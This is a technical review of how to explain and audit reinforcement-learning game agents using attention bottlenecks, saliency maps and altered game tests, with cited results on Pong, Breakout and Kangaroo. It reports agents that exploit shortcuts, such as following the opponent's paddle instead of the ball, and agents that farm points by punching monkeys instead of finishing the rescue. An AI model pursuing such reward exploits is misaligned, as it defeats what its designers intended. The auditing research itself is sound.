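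The Hide&Seek experiments used tables of data and images of the digits 3 and 8. In practice, the method draws a value for each hidden feature independently. In a game frame, this would produce speckled areas that a controller could easily detect as fake, so a version for agents would probably need a model that fills hidden areas with plausible scenery. Even on real credit card data with artificial labels, between 28% and 39% of the features that Hide&Seek selected in the three tasks with a switch were irrelevant.

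### Running the evaluator test on a policy

Jethani and colleagues tested classifiers, so their evaluator must be adapted for use on an agent. The adapted version can't simply feed masked frames to the trained agent because, as *ReShap* (2026) points out, a policy generally has no defined behaviour on partial inputs, and masking can create situations unlike any in training. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) proposes instead averaging the policy's action probabilities over all situations that match the visible part.

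Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to estimate this average. They hide random parts of the states that an agent visits and minimise the average of

(π(x, a) − π̂(x, a | C))²,

where π(x, a) is the agent's probability of action a in state x, and π̂ is the network's estimate from the visible features C. They use the estimates to divide the credit for an action among features, but the same network can serve as an evaluator for encoding. The test would run as follows:

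1. Record many episodes of the trained agent, with the frames, the selected patches and the action probabilities. Set some whole episodes aside for testing, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
2. Train the evaluator to predict the action probabilities from frames with randomly hidden patches.
3. Train a second network to predict them from the agent's real selections, so that it can learn any code.
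4. Compare the log scores of both networks on the test episodes, using the agent's real selections. Also record how well the evaluator does with the whole frame and with nothing visible.

Suppose that in DoomTakeCover the evaluator predicts the agent's move correctly 45% of the time from the selected patches and 40% of the time with nothing visible, while the second network reaches 90%. The choice of patches would then contain most of the information about the move. If both networks reached 88%, the visible content would be enough to explain nearly all of the agent's decisions.

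If a random mask keeps each of 529 patches visible with a probability of one half, about 265 are visible on average, give or take 12, so the evaluator will practically never train on a frame with only ten. A poor result on such a frame could then reflect unfamiliar input instead of encoding. To avoid this, the tester should first draw the number of visible patches, so that ten comes up often, and then draw which patches to show. The one-pixel result for digits has the same weakness, though one pixel clearly can't identify ten digits. Jethani and colleagues checked their evaluator against 2,048 separately trained models, one for each possible subset of eleven features, and found only small differences.

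Memory can also produce a false alarm. If the agent dodges a fireball it saw half a second ago, the current patches won't explain the move, and the second network may do better only because the selections follow the agent's movements. Both networks should therefore receive the last several frames, each masked with its own selection. They must predict the action the agent takes, even where another would be better, because the test is meant to find what determined this agent's behaviour. For a soft attention map, the tester also has to choose a cutoff below which a location counts as hidden, and should repeat the test with several.

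The agent that drove through noise would be a good first case. If its patches only mark where the road is not, an evaluator given ten patches of noise in their places should predict the steering about as well as the second network does. A large gap in accuracy would mean that the choice among the noise patches gives the controller additional information.

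## Explaining an unrestricted policy after training

A developer can train an agent without a bottleneck and then apply post-hoc attribution to it. This leaves the agent's score unchanged and also works on existing agents. But a saliency map shows only how the policy reacts to particular changes in the image, so its value depends on which changes the method makes and whether anyone tests the conclusions drawn from it.

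### Three ways to compute a saliency map

**Gradients** are the cheapest. Some agents estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action a in image s. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, approximate this estimate near the current image as a weighted sum of the pixels:

Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b, with w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s.

A gradient map shows how strongly the network's output responds to a very small change in each pixel. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Suppose an enemy has a brightness of 200 and the network reacts the same way to any brightness above 100. Raising the brightness to 201 makes no difference, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the enemy would change the action.

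**Blurring** tests a larger change. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* because gradient maps were hard to interpret. Their method has four steps:

1. Make a blurred copy A of the current frame I.
2. Choose a spot (i, j) and blend the copy into the frame around it: Φ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M. The mask M is a bell curve centred on the spot, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
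3. Run the agent on Φ, leaving its memory of earlier frames unchanged.
4. Compute the saliency of the spot, S = ½ ‖u − u′‖², where u and u′ are the lists of action scores without and with the blur. Softmax turns these scores into action probabilities.

For a map of the value estimate V, the last step uses ½ (V − V′)² instead. The frames are 80 by 80 pixels, and Greydanus and colleagues test every fifth pixel in each direction. Each frame therefore needs 16 × 16 = 256 blurred copies, or 257 forward passes including the original. Testing every pixel would take 6,401 passes. The same passes produce both maps, because one network outputs the policy and the value. A video of 2,000 frames needs about half a million passes.

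The formula can give high saliency to a spot that has no effect on the policy. If blurring a spot raises the action scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 2 and 1, the saliency is 1.5, but the action probabilities don't change because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The formula can also miss a uniform area that does affect the policy. If an agent steers towards a patch of plain background because no enemy is there, blurring leaves the patch unchanged, so the map gives it no saliency. A built-in attention map could at least show that the agent attended to the patch.

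**Object saliency**, also from Iyer and colleagues, removes whole objects. The method finds them by comparing the frame with stored pictures of each object, paints one over with the background colour, and computes

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a),

where s₀ is the frame without the object. If removing a ghost raises the value of moving right from 10 to 14, the ghost scores −4, so the sign shows whether an object makes the action better or worse. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at 2k forward passes for k objects, but k + 1 are enough if one computes the original value only once. The method needs a picture of every object and can't mark anything that is not on the list, such as the shape of a corridor.

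### What happened when researchers tested the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps to support claims about agents, 46 claims in all.

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
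| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Every claim rested on the assumption that the agent focused on the bright areas. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Three claims had further evidence. One of these was that a Ms Pacman agent had memorised its route. When the researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route, the agent went past without eating it.

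Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what behaviour follows. A tester can then change the game and check whether the saliency changes as the claim predicts. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state. The game then draws the new frame, so the frame is always one that the game's rules could produce, unlike a frame with a blurred spot. They tested three claims on agents with the standard Atari network, using gradient, perturbation and object maps.

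Good Breakout agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind the wall. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. But when researchers shifted the bricks, saliency weakened for shifts to the left and strengthened for shifts to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The agent therefore did not respond to all tunnels alike, but it may still have learned to aim at tunnels where it usually digs them. The test measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball.

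In Amidar, a maze game similar to Ms Pacman, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by occasionally resetting the display to zero, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. These changes lowered the agent's reward by varying amounts, typically because it died early, while the saliency of the display stayed close to normal. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.29 for any method, which accounts for about 8% of the variation.

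Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour. The maps were still useful because they highlighted a display that affected the agent's play. They did not show how the agent used the display or which changes to it would harm its play the most.

**Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies close to the player seemed to be more salient, as expected if the agent had learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its object saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. They report no correlation for blurring either, but their table shows one between −0.19 and −0.32 for every enemy, meaning that closer enemies tended to be more salient. This pattern mostly disappeared when they moved the enemies, with a detectable correlation (−0.13) only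 for the enemy with the most data. The weak link in ordinary play may therefore have come from something else that varied with distance.

The researchers conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but not establish them. They tested only three claims about two games, and they picked behaviours that were atypical, interesting or popular, so their results can't show how often such explanations fail. The survey is stronger evidence of a problem, because it found that almost nobody had checked such explanations.

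### Which criticisms also apply to built-in maps

The nine claims based on built-in attention came from Mott and colleagues and from Nikulin and colleagues. Atrey and colleagues found no experiment supporting any of them. One claim was that the Space Invaders agent dodges when a bullet crosses a "trip wire". Mott and colleagues did run an experiment of the right kind when they pasted a fish into Seaquest, but the list does not include it.

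However the map was made, a bright cell over a tunnel doesn't show that the agent recognises tunnels, and steady attention to a score display doesn't show how the agent uses it. None of the three tests included a built-in map, but the same edits to the game would work on one. A tester could shift the bricks and record whether the attention and the agent's shots follow the tunnel.

The objection to unnatural inputs applies less to built-in maps, because the agent produces them from the real frame. It applies again only when a tester blurs or repaints frames to check the map. A strict bottleneck can also refute some claims without an experiment. If no information about the Amidar score display passed through the bottleneck, either as content or by encoding, then the agent did not use the display, whereas a saliency map on which the display is dark would not prove this.

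### A mask network for a fixed policy

Blurring tests one spot at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of several. A newer approach trains a second network to mask the image, keeping a set of pixels that is enough for the agent's decision. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) placed such a network in front of an already trained agent. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead trained the mask network so that the agent earned the same reward with the mask as without it. That objective is harder to optimise because no gradient runs from the environment's reward back to the mask, so the mask network has to learn by reinforcement.

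VisionMask, which Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, produces a separate mask for every possible action. To apply a mask m to a frame s, it computes

s ⊙ m + r ⊙ (1 − m),

where r is a replacement picture, usually the plain background of the game. The agent's own weights stay fixed, and training pursues three aims:

- When the agent receives the frame through the mask for its chosen action, it should choose that action again. The masks for other actions should favour it less.
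- When the agent receives only what a mask leaves out, it should have no preference among the actions.
- The average mask value should be close to a small target, such as 0.1, since otherwise the network could simply show everything.

Zuo and colleagues trained the masks on about 7,800 to 16,000 frames per environment and compared them with five other methods. Accuracy is the percentage of test frames on which the agent chose the same action from the masked frame as from the original. Deletion and insertion are the average probability of the original action as pixels are removed or added in order of importance, as in *CAMAL*. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion. "Best other" is the best result among the five other methods on that measure.

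| Environment | Accuracy, VisionMask | Accuracy, best other | Accuracy, blurring | Deletion, VisionMask | Deletion, best other | Insertion, VisionMask | Insertion, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9 | 92.2 | 16.9 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 67.6 | 49.0 |
| Enduro | 98.7 | 90.3 | 27.4 | 32.9 | 33.3 | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 | 95.3 | 44.6 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 34.3 | 30.0 |
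| Ms Pacman | 98.7 | 97.6 | 46.1 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 | 84.2 | 75.2 | 14.2 | 14.4 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Highway driving | 98.1 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 25.8 | 25.6 |

VisionMask leads on 17 of the 18 comparisons, but the accuracy metric favours it. Accuracy measures whether the policy chooses the same action from the masked frame, which VisionMask is trained to achieve, whereas blur maps were not designed to be used as masks. Deletion and insertion are fairer because they depend only on how each map ranks the pixels. On these two metrics, VisionMask's lead is large only for insertion in Super Mario Bros, and several of its other leads are too small to trust without repeated training runs.

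The scores also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. In Super Mario Bros, VisionMask's insertion score was 67.5 with the plain background, 56.9 with a blur, 54.5 with the average colour and 51.7 with black. This 15.8-point range is nearly as large as VisionMask's lead over the next best method. For deletion, where lower is better, black gave the best score, 16.8 against 20.4 for the plain background. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, also warns that such scores depend on the replacement and on how many pixels change at once. Comparisons between methods should therefore use several replacements.

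A fixed agent can't learn a code from the mask network, which prevents one form of encoding. But the mask network processes the whole frame and is trained to produce whatever mask makes the agent repeat its action. It might find a few pixels that trigger "left" in the agent's network even though the agent originally moved left because of something else. An evaluator trained on random masks would be a useful check, but Zuo and colleagues did not use one.

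In frames edited by hand, removing a highlighted piranha plant changed Mario's action from moving left to jumping right, and removing a shark in Seaquest stopped the agent from firing. In another Mario scene, removing a highlighted brick wall changed the action, while removing the ground behind Mario did not. This comparison is the most informative because it includes a control, but it is a single example.

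### Saliency maps over the course of training

A single map is easy to over-interpret. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) averaged maps over many frames and followed them throughout training. They call the result attention, although most of their agents are unrestricted policies and the maps are post-hoc.

Beylier and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of the previous layer in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, keeping the total the same. They then add up the relevance inside each object and average it over the same 50 frames at every stage of training, so any change in an object's share must come from the agent.

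One study trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on four Atari games. In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted relevance from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores improved much. Later, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but about 20% in A2C and PPO. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all scored around 400, so this difference was not visible in their scores.

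The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost almost all of their score, while A2C and PPO were hardly affected. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks made no difference to any of them. The maps had suggested a weakness and a change to the game confirmed it, which is the kind of test that Atrey and colleagues ask for.

DQN and QR-DQN learn from a store of past experience, whereas A2C and PPO learn only from recent play. With a small store, DQN's share for the bricks fell to about 25% and the agent coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker, so the store explains only part of the difference.

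To study the effect of rewards, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong. The first had one ball. The second added a ball that earned nothing, and the third gave a point each time the agent hit the added ball. Relevance concentrated on the original ball in the second version and on the added ball in the third. In trials where the agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one with more relevance. Agents from the second version still sometimes chased the worthless ball, which retained some relevance. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the pattern.

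A third experiment used a simulated human arm that had to press one of four buttons. The agent relied more on its sense of the arm's position than on vision, probably because the buttons never moved. When the buttons moved during training, they received a larger share of the relevance, but the task became so much harder that the average score fell from 76 to −4.5. Repeating the analysis with gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive.

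Object size can also bias these averages. In Pong, doubling the ball's size increased its share even before the agent had learned anything, so shares for objects of different sizes are hard to compare. Someone has to label the objects in advance, and the method can't show whether the agent relies on a relation such as the distance between the ball and the paddle.

### What the maps leave open

Post-hoc methods differ in how much access they need. Blurring requires only the agent's inputs and outputs. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes this as the major advantage of perturbation methods. An outside auditor can therefore use blurring without seeing the network. Gradients and relevance propagation need the network's weights. Training VisionMask also needs them, but the finished mask network needs only the frames.

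Different methods also produce different maps. Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods and found none that suited every situation. SARFA, a version of blurring that discounts effects on other actions, was best at showing what mattered for the value of a particular action. Covering patches of the image or hiding random parts worked better for the value of the situation as a whole. They also found that each map reflects only the agent's sensitivity to the type of change that method makes. Part of that sensitivity may be a reaction to unfamiliar images.

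In the Pong experiments of Beylier and colleagues, gradient and blur maps placed more than 60% of the saliency on the background, while relevance propagation placed more of it on the objects. They therefore preferred relevance propagation. But a map that highlights objects is more plausible, not necessarily more faithful, because the agent may use the background. Their main findings in Breakout and Pong are more convincing because all four methods reproduced them.

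An unmarked region may still have influenced the action, which is the main weakness of these maps for someone who wants to rule out a cause. Greydanus and colleagues found that just before a winning shot in Pong, their agent's map was bright around its own paddle and almost dark at the ball. They inferred that the agent was exploiting the predictable game and did not need to follow the ball closely. But the blur leaves the agent's memory intact, so the agent may have known the ball's position from earlier frames. In a separate test, shrinking the numbers in the agent's memory by 1% affected the policy most just before the ball reached the paddle. That fits the idea that the agent was relying on memory, although the researchers note that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

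The true reasons for a trained network's actions are unknown, so researchers cannot check an explanation against them. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, observe that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps only in an experiment where they had planted the decisive pixels themselves. Maier and colleagues propose testing attribution methods on the Atari console instead of on an agent. They rebuilt the console as two programs that reproduce all 64 supported games pixel for pixel and work with gradient methods. Because every step of the console's operation is known, a researcher can check whether a method correctly traces a pixel on the screen back to the joystick. So far they have shown only that such tests are feasible, and a method that passes them could still fail on a learned policy.

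## Auditing an agent for a wrong reason: built-in maps against later attribution

To test whether a built-in attention map helps an auditor more than a saliency map computed afterwards, researchers could plant a flaw in an agent and measure how often auditors find it with each map. No published study appears to have made this comparison. Beylier and colleagues write that most work on saliency in reinforcement learning introduces either new saliency methods or new agents with built-in attention, and that systematic, quantitative analysis is lacking. The closest evidence comes from a well-documented flaw in agents that play Pong and a few studies of how well explanations help people understand agents.

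### What a fair comparison would need

The experimenters would train agents with a bottleneck and unrestricted agents on the same games, some with a planted flaw and some without. They would then have to alter the game to confirm that each flawed agent depends on its flaw. Architecture can change what an agent learns, so the same training game may produce a strong shortcut in one design and a weak one in another. Auditors would then miss more flaws in the second design for a reason unrelated to its maps.

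The auditors should not know which agents are flawed, how many there are or what kind of flaw to expect. The experimenters would assign them at random to four groups:

- One group gets the bottleneck agents with their built-in maps.
- One group gets the same bottleneck agents with post-hoc saliency maps.
- One group gets the unrestricted agents with post-hoc saliency maps.
- One group gets only videos of the agents playing.

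The second group is easy to forget, but without it, a difference between built-in and post-hoc maps could just as easily come from a difference between the agents. All groups need the same total time, including time to compute the maps, and the same access to altered versions of the game.

Scoring has to count false alarms, because an auditor who rejects every agent catches every flawed one. Suppose there are 20 agents, 10 of them flawed. One group of auditors rejects 9 flawed agents and 6 sound ones, and another rejects 7 flawed agents and 1 sound one. The first group catches more flawed agents, but its detection rate minus its false alarm rate is only 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points, against 70 − 10 = 60 for the second. False alarms matter more when flaws are rare. If one agent in twenty were flawed, then at the same rates about 7% of the first group's rejections would be correct, and about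 27% of the second's. Auditors should also have to name the flaw, since rejecting a flawed agent for a mistaken reason doesn't help anyone repair it.

Such a study would need to be fairly large. Distinguishing detection rates of 60% and 80% takes about 80 independent judgements per group, and judgements by the same auditor or about the same agent are not independent. The flaws should also vary in kind, because a map that exposes reliance on a score display may not help auditors find a flaw that involves two relevant objects, as in Pong.

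### The shortcut in Pong

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle up and down the right side of the screen to return a ball, and the game's program controls the opponent's paddle on the left. The first side to reach 21 points wins. The agent's score is its points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that an agent can win Pong while largely ignoring the ball. Their agent has a concept bottleneck, which lets through only named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. The agent first receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas then compute relations such as distance and speed, and a small network learns to choose actions from these numbers. Finally, the researchers convert the network into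 a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. In the situation they examined, the tree chose the move from the vertical distance between the two paddles.

This works because the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. A correlation r leaves a fraction √(1 − r²) of the spread unexplained, here about 0.09. If the ball's height varies evenly over a playing field of about 156 pixels, its standard deviation is 45 pixels, and the opponent's paddle gives the ball's height to within about 4 pixels. That is accurate enough to hit the ball with the agent's own paddle, which is 16 pixels high. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

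To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the concept agent and ordinary agents trained on pixels fell to the level of random play. The researchers then trained a concept agent without the opponent in its list of objects. This agent coped with the invisible opponent and scored 17.5 in normal Pong, against 17.2 for the agent with the full list, so the shortcut had brought no measurable advantage.

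### What each kind of map would show

Saliency maps of the pixel agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as an auditor would expect from a sound agent. A good player watches the opponent in order to aim past it, and the opponent's position also affects the value estimate because it changes how likely the next point is. A highlighted opponent's paddle therefore has at least three possible explanations: the agent uses it to find the ball, to aim, or to estimate value. Maps that mark several objects as important without showing how the agent combines them cannot detect the shortcut of using the paddle to find the ball. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2023) makes this claim about post-hoc explanations in general, which is too strong.

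Object saliency, which removes one object at a time, should do better in principle. If the agent ignores the ball and relies on the opponent's paddle, painting over the ball should hardly change its action, while painting over the paddle should change it a lot. But any change may be partly a reaction to the unfamiliar image.

A soft attention map with weight on the opponent's paddle would probably leave the same three explanations open. A selector of image patches would mark the paddle more sharply but would not narrow the explanations any further. A mask from an object detector would show all three objects in every frame.

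A dark paddle on the map would be more informative. If no information about the opponent's paddle ever passed the bottleneck, the agent could not be following it, and the auditor could drop the hypothesis. To infer this from the map, the auditor would need the earlier checks on receptive fields and memory, and would also have to rule out encoding. A selector that processes the whole frame could encode the opponent's height in its choice of location, by picking an empty spot near the agent's own paddle at the same height as the opponent. The map would then show only background there, but the controller would still receive the opponent's height.

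The decision tree was more useful than any of these maps because it named both a relation (the distance between the paddles) and the action that followed from it. It could name the relation only because someone had supplied the list of relations in advance. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that, for games such as Ms Pacman, the list would also need some description of the maze.

### Letting the two cues disagree

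When the ball and the opponent's paddle stay at the same height, ordinary play can't show which of them the agent follows. A variant called Lazy Enemy separates them by making the opponent stand still after it returns the ball, until the agent hits it. Suppose the agent's paddle is at row 100, counted from the top, the ball is heading for row 140, and the opponent has stopped at row 60. The agent will move down if it follows the ball and up if it follows the opponent. Each frame still shows the usual objects, and they look the same as before, so this test is less open to the objection about strange images than hiding the opponent is.

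Blüml and colleagues ran both tests on the agents from their study of object masks (OCCAM). The table also includes two pixel agents trained with other methods, DQN and C51. The scores are again interquartile means over three seeds, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| What the agent receives | Normal game | Opponent stands still | Range | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (PPO) | 21.00 | −4.38 | −11 to 0 | not reported |
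| Pixels (DQN) | 21.00 | 3.44 | 0 to 6 | not reported |
| Pixels (C51) | 20.81 | 18.00 | 16 to 19 | not reported |
| Object masks | 21.00 | 20.00 | 20 to 20 | 21.00 |
| Binary masks | 21.00 | 11.25 | −2 to 20 | 21.00 |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 8.25 | 3 to 14 | 21.00 |
| Class planes | 21.00 | 12.44 | −1 to 20 | 21.00 |
| Symbolic object list | 21.00 | −21.00 | −21 to −21 | −20.88 |

The agent with the most readable input did worst. It received a short list of object positions, which a person can check number by number, and it lost every point when the opponent stood still. A readable input does not by itself remove the shortcut and may make it easier to learn, since the opponent's height is a single number in the list. The concept agent of Delfosse and colleagues had learned the same shortcut from a similar list. Its decision tree helped the researchers find the flaw and its editable list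 helped them repair it, but neither had prevented it.

It is less clear why the masks helped. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks favour things that are close together, and the ball comes close to the agent's paddle while the opponent never does. But the pixel agent also has a convolutional network and it failed, so this can't be the whole explanation. C51, another pixel agent, kept most of its score without any mask. Chance differences between training runs may also contribute, since each design had only three seeds. The wide range for binary masks, from −2 to 20, suggests that the result depended heavily on the run.

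The last column suggests that auditors who delete a cue may miss a reliance that a conflict between cues would reveal. All four masked agents played perfectly with the opponent hidden, yet three of them lost a good part of their score when it stood still. They may have used the ball when there was nothing else to follow, but still followed the opponent when it was visible. Alternatively, their scores may have fallen because an opponent that has been standing still can return the ball at unfamiliar angles, whereas a hidden one plays as usual. The score alone cannot separate these explanations, but recording which way the agent moves at moments like the one in the example would.

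The results also depend on a technical setting. In the tests above, the game carried out every action exactly as the agent chose it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, repeated the test with "sticky actions", which means that the game ignores the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats the previous action:

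| Agent | Normal game | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels (PPO) | 18 | −15 |
| Pixels (DQN) | 19 | −15 |
| Pixels (C51) | 5 | −13 |
| Pixels (IMPALA) | 9 | 6 |
| Object masks | 18 | 12 |
| Binary masks | 19 | 12 |

Both studies took their DQN and C51 agents from the same public collection. C51 seemed almost unaffected by the change in the first test but failed in the second. Without randomness, an agent can win by repeating a memorised sequence of moves, which may hide a weakness until something disturbs the sequence. With object masks, the loss was also larger in the second test, at 6 points instead of 1. IMPALA, a pixel agent with a different training method and a larger network, lost little, though it was not very good at the normal game.

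An agent's score could drop in an altered game simply because the game has become harder. To check this, the same team had about 130 people play 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People did better in the altered version than in the original in 13 of the 15 games, including Pong with the lazy opponent. These results give an auditor evidence that a competent player should not have lost points, which most robustness tests don't provide, although the study measured how well people play, not how well they audit.

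Knowing what an agent attends to helps even less when the flaw is in its goal. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points than the rescue. Monkeys are dangerous, so a map that highlights them looks reasonable. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues removed the monkeys and their coconuts, which left the way to the joey clear. Six pixel agents that had scored between 6,244 and 14,269 points then scored between 0 and 81. Part of the fall is unavoidable because there is nothing left to punch, but the agents also failed to collect the fruit or reach the joey, which still earn points. Delfosse and colleagues gave their own agent an extra reward for progress towards the joey, and it then completed the level.

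### Whether maps help people find flaws

Greydanus and colleagues came closest to an audit test. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, and the pixels' brightness revealed the action that a strong expert agent would choose. One group of agents learned to imitate the expert from these frames, so they could copy its action without understanding the game. Control agents saw hint pixels with random values. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

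They then showed 31 students videos of one overfitted agent and one control agent and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the plain videos, 11 students (35.5%) chose the control agent and 15 chose the overfitted one. After watching the videos with saliency maps, 18 (58.1%) chose the control agent and 8 the overfitted one. The maps apparently helped, but 13 of the 31 students still answered wrongly or could not tell. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. The flaw was unusually easy to see on a map because the hint pixels sit apart from the game and, unlike the opponent's paddle in Pong, have no legitimate use. Because the students compared only one pair of agents, the study cannot provide a false alarm rate.

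Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people without training in AI. At each of 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, the participants predicted which of four objects an agent would attack, and at the end they described how it made its decisions. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars with the agent's predictions for each type of reward, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group with both gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012) but the saliency maps did not (p = 0.086).

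The agent also had a flaw that nobody had planted. It expected large penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked enemies. Only 8 people pointed this out, all of them from the group that had seen the reward bars. They made up about one in eight of that group, although the study had not asked anyone to look for flaws. The saliency maps had a different strength. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen the maps. The researchers had introduced the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages people to treat a bright area as the focus of the agent's attention. Atrey and colleagues found the same assumption behind every claim in their survey.

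Reward explanations also helped participants work out an agent's priorities in two studies described in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Showing which reward had influenced a decision was generally more useful than showing a summary of important moments, though the summary helped when two agents differed only slightly. For a flaw like the one in Kangaroo, an auditor should probably look at predicted rewards before any map.

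In studies of Pacman agents, saliency maps have done little to help people understand the agents. Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people whether an object saliency map matched a video they had just watched. Accuracy was 56.5% in the first half of the trials and 65.5% in the second, where guessing would give about 50%. People predicted the agent's next move no better with the maps than with plain screenshots. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed more than a hundred online participants short videos of Pacman agents with different priorities. The videos showed either typical moments or moments when the choice of action mattered a great deal, each with or without saliency maps. The choice of moments strongly affected how well people understood the agents. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was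 some evidence that they helped people recognise what information an agent relied on.

All of these maps were post-hoc, so the studies do not show how people would do with built-in ones. Evidence from outside reinforcement learning suggests that making a model transparent by design can make people worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula's weight for each feature, and others saw only its result. People who saw a transparent formula with few features were better at predicting its output. But those who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The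 formula had at most eight inputs and was far simpler than any Atari agent. An attention map changes many times a second, so the risk of overload in an audit may well be higher.

### A procedure for an audit

The evidence supports using maps to choose which possible wrong reasons to test, and altered games to decide whether the agent acts on them. An audit before approving an agent could go as follows.

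1. List what the agent is supposed to use and what else could predict the same thing. Record ordinary play and compute how strongly the positions of the objects correlate. In Pong, this table alone would reveal the near-perfect match between the ball and the opponent's paddle, before anyone had looked at a map. For many Atari games, OCAtari can read the object positions from the console's memory, on average 50 times faster than from the image.
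2. Look at maps from many moments, especially those where the choice of action matters most, and from failures as well as successes. Note anything unexpected, but also note expected objects that have a rival on the list.
3. Turn each suspicion into a prediction that could fail, such as "if the opponent stops at row 60 while the ball heads for row 140, the agent will move up". Write it down before running the test.
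4. Alter the game so that the two cues disagree. Where possible, change the state of the game and let it draw the frame, and make a second change of similar size that should not matter.
5. Check that the altered game is still fair. Either let people play it or train a new agent on it and see whether it reaches a normal score.
6. Measure the agent's movements as well as its score, with and without random repetition of actions.
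7. If the prediction holds, remove the cue or vary it during training, then run the same tests on the new agent.

Averages over several training runs help someone choose a design, but they reveal little about a single trained agent. For example, a binary-mask agent for Pong could come from a run that scores near 20 against the lazy opponent or from one that loses to it. Each agent therefore needs its own tests, and needs them again after any retraining.

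A strict bottleneck saves work in the second step because it leaves the auditor fewer objects to consider. Pong has five objects (two paddles, the ball and two score displays), which make ten pairs to test for conflicting cues. If the auditor can show that the bottleneck never lets through information about the score displays, only three objects and three pairs remain. In a game with twenty objects, excluding half would reduce the number of pairs from 190 to 45. A post-hoc map can suggest which pairs to test first, but the auditor can't safely skip the others.

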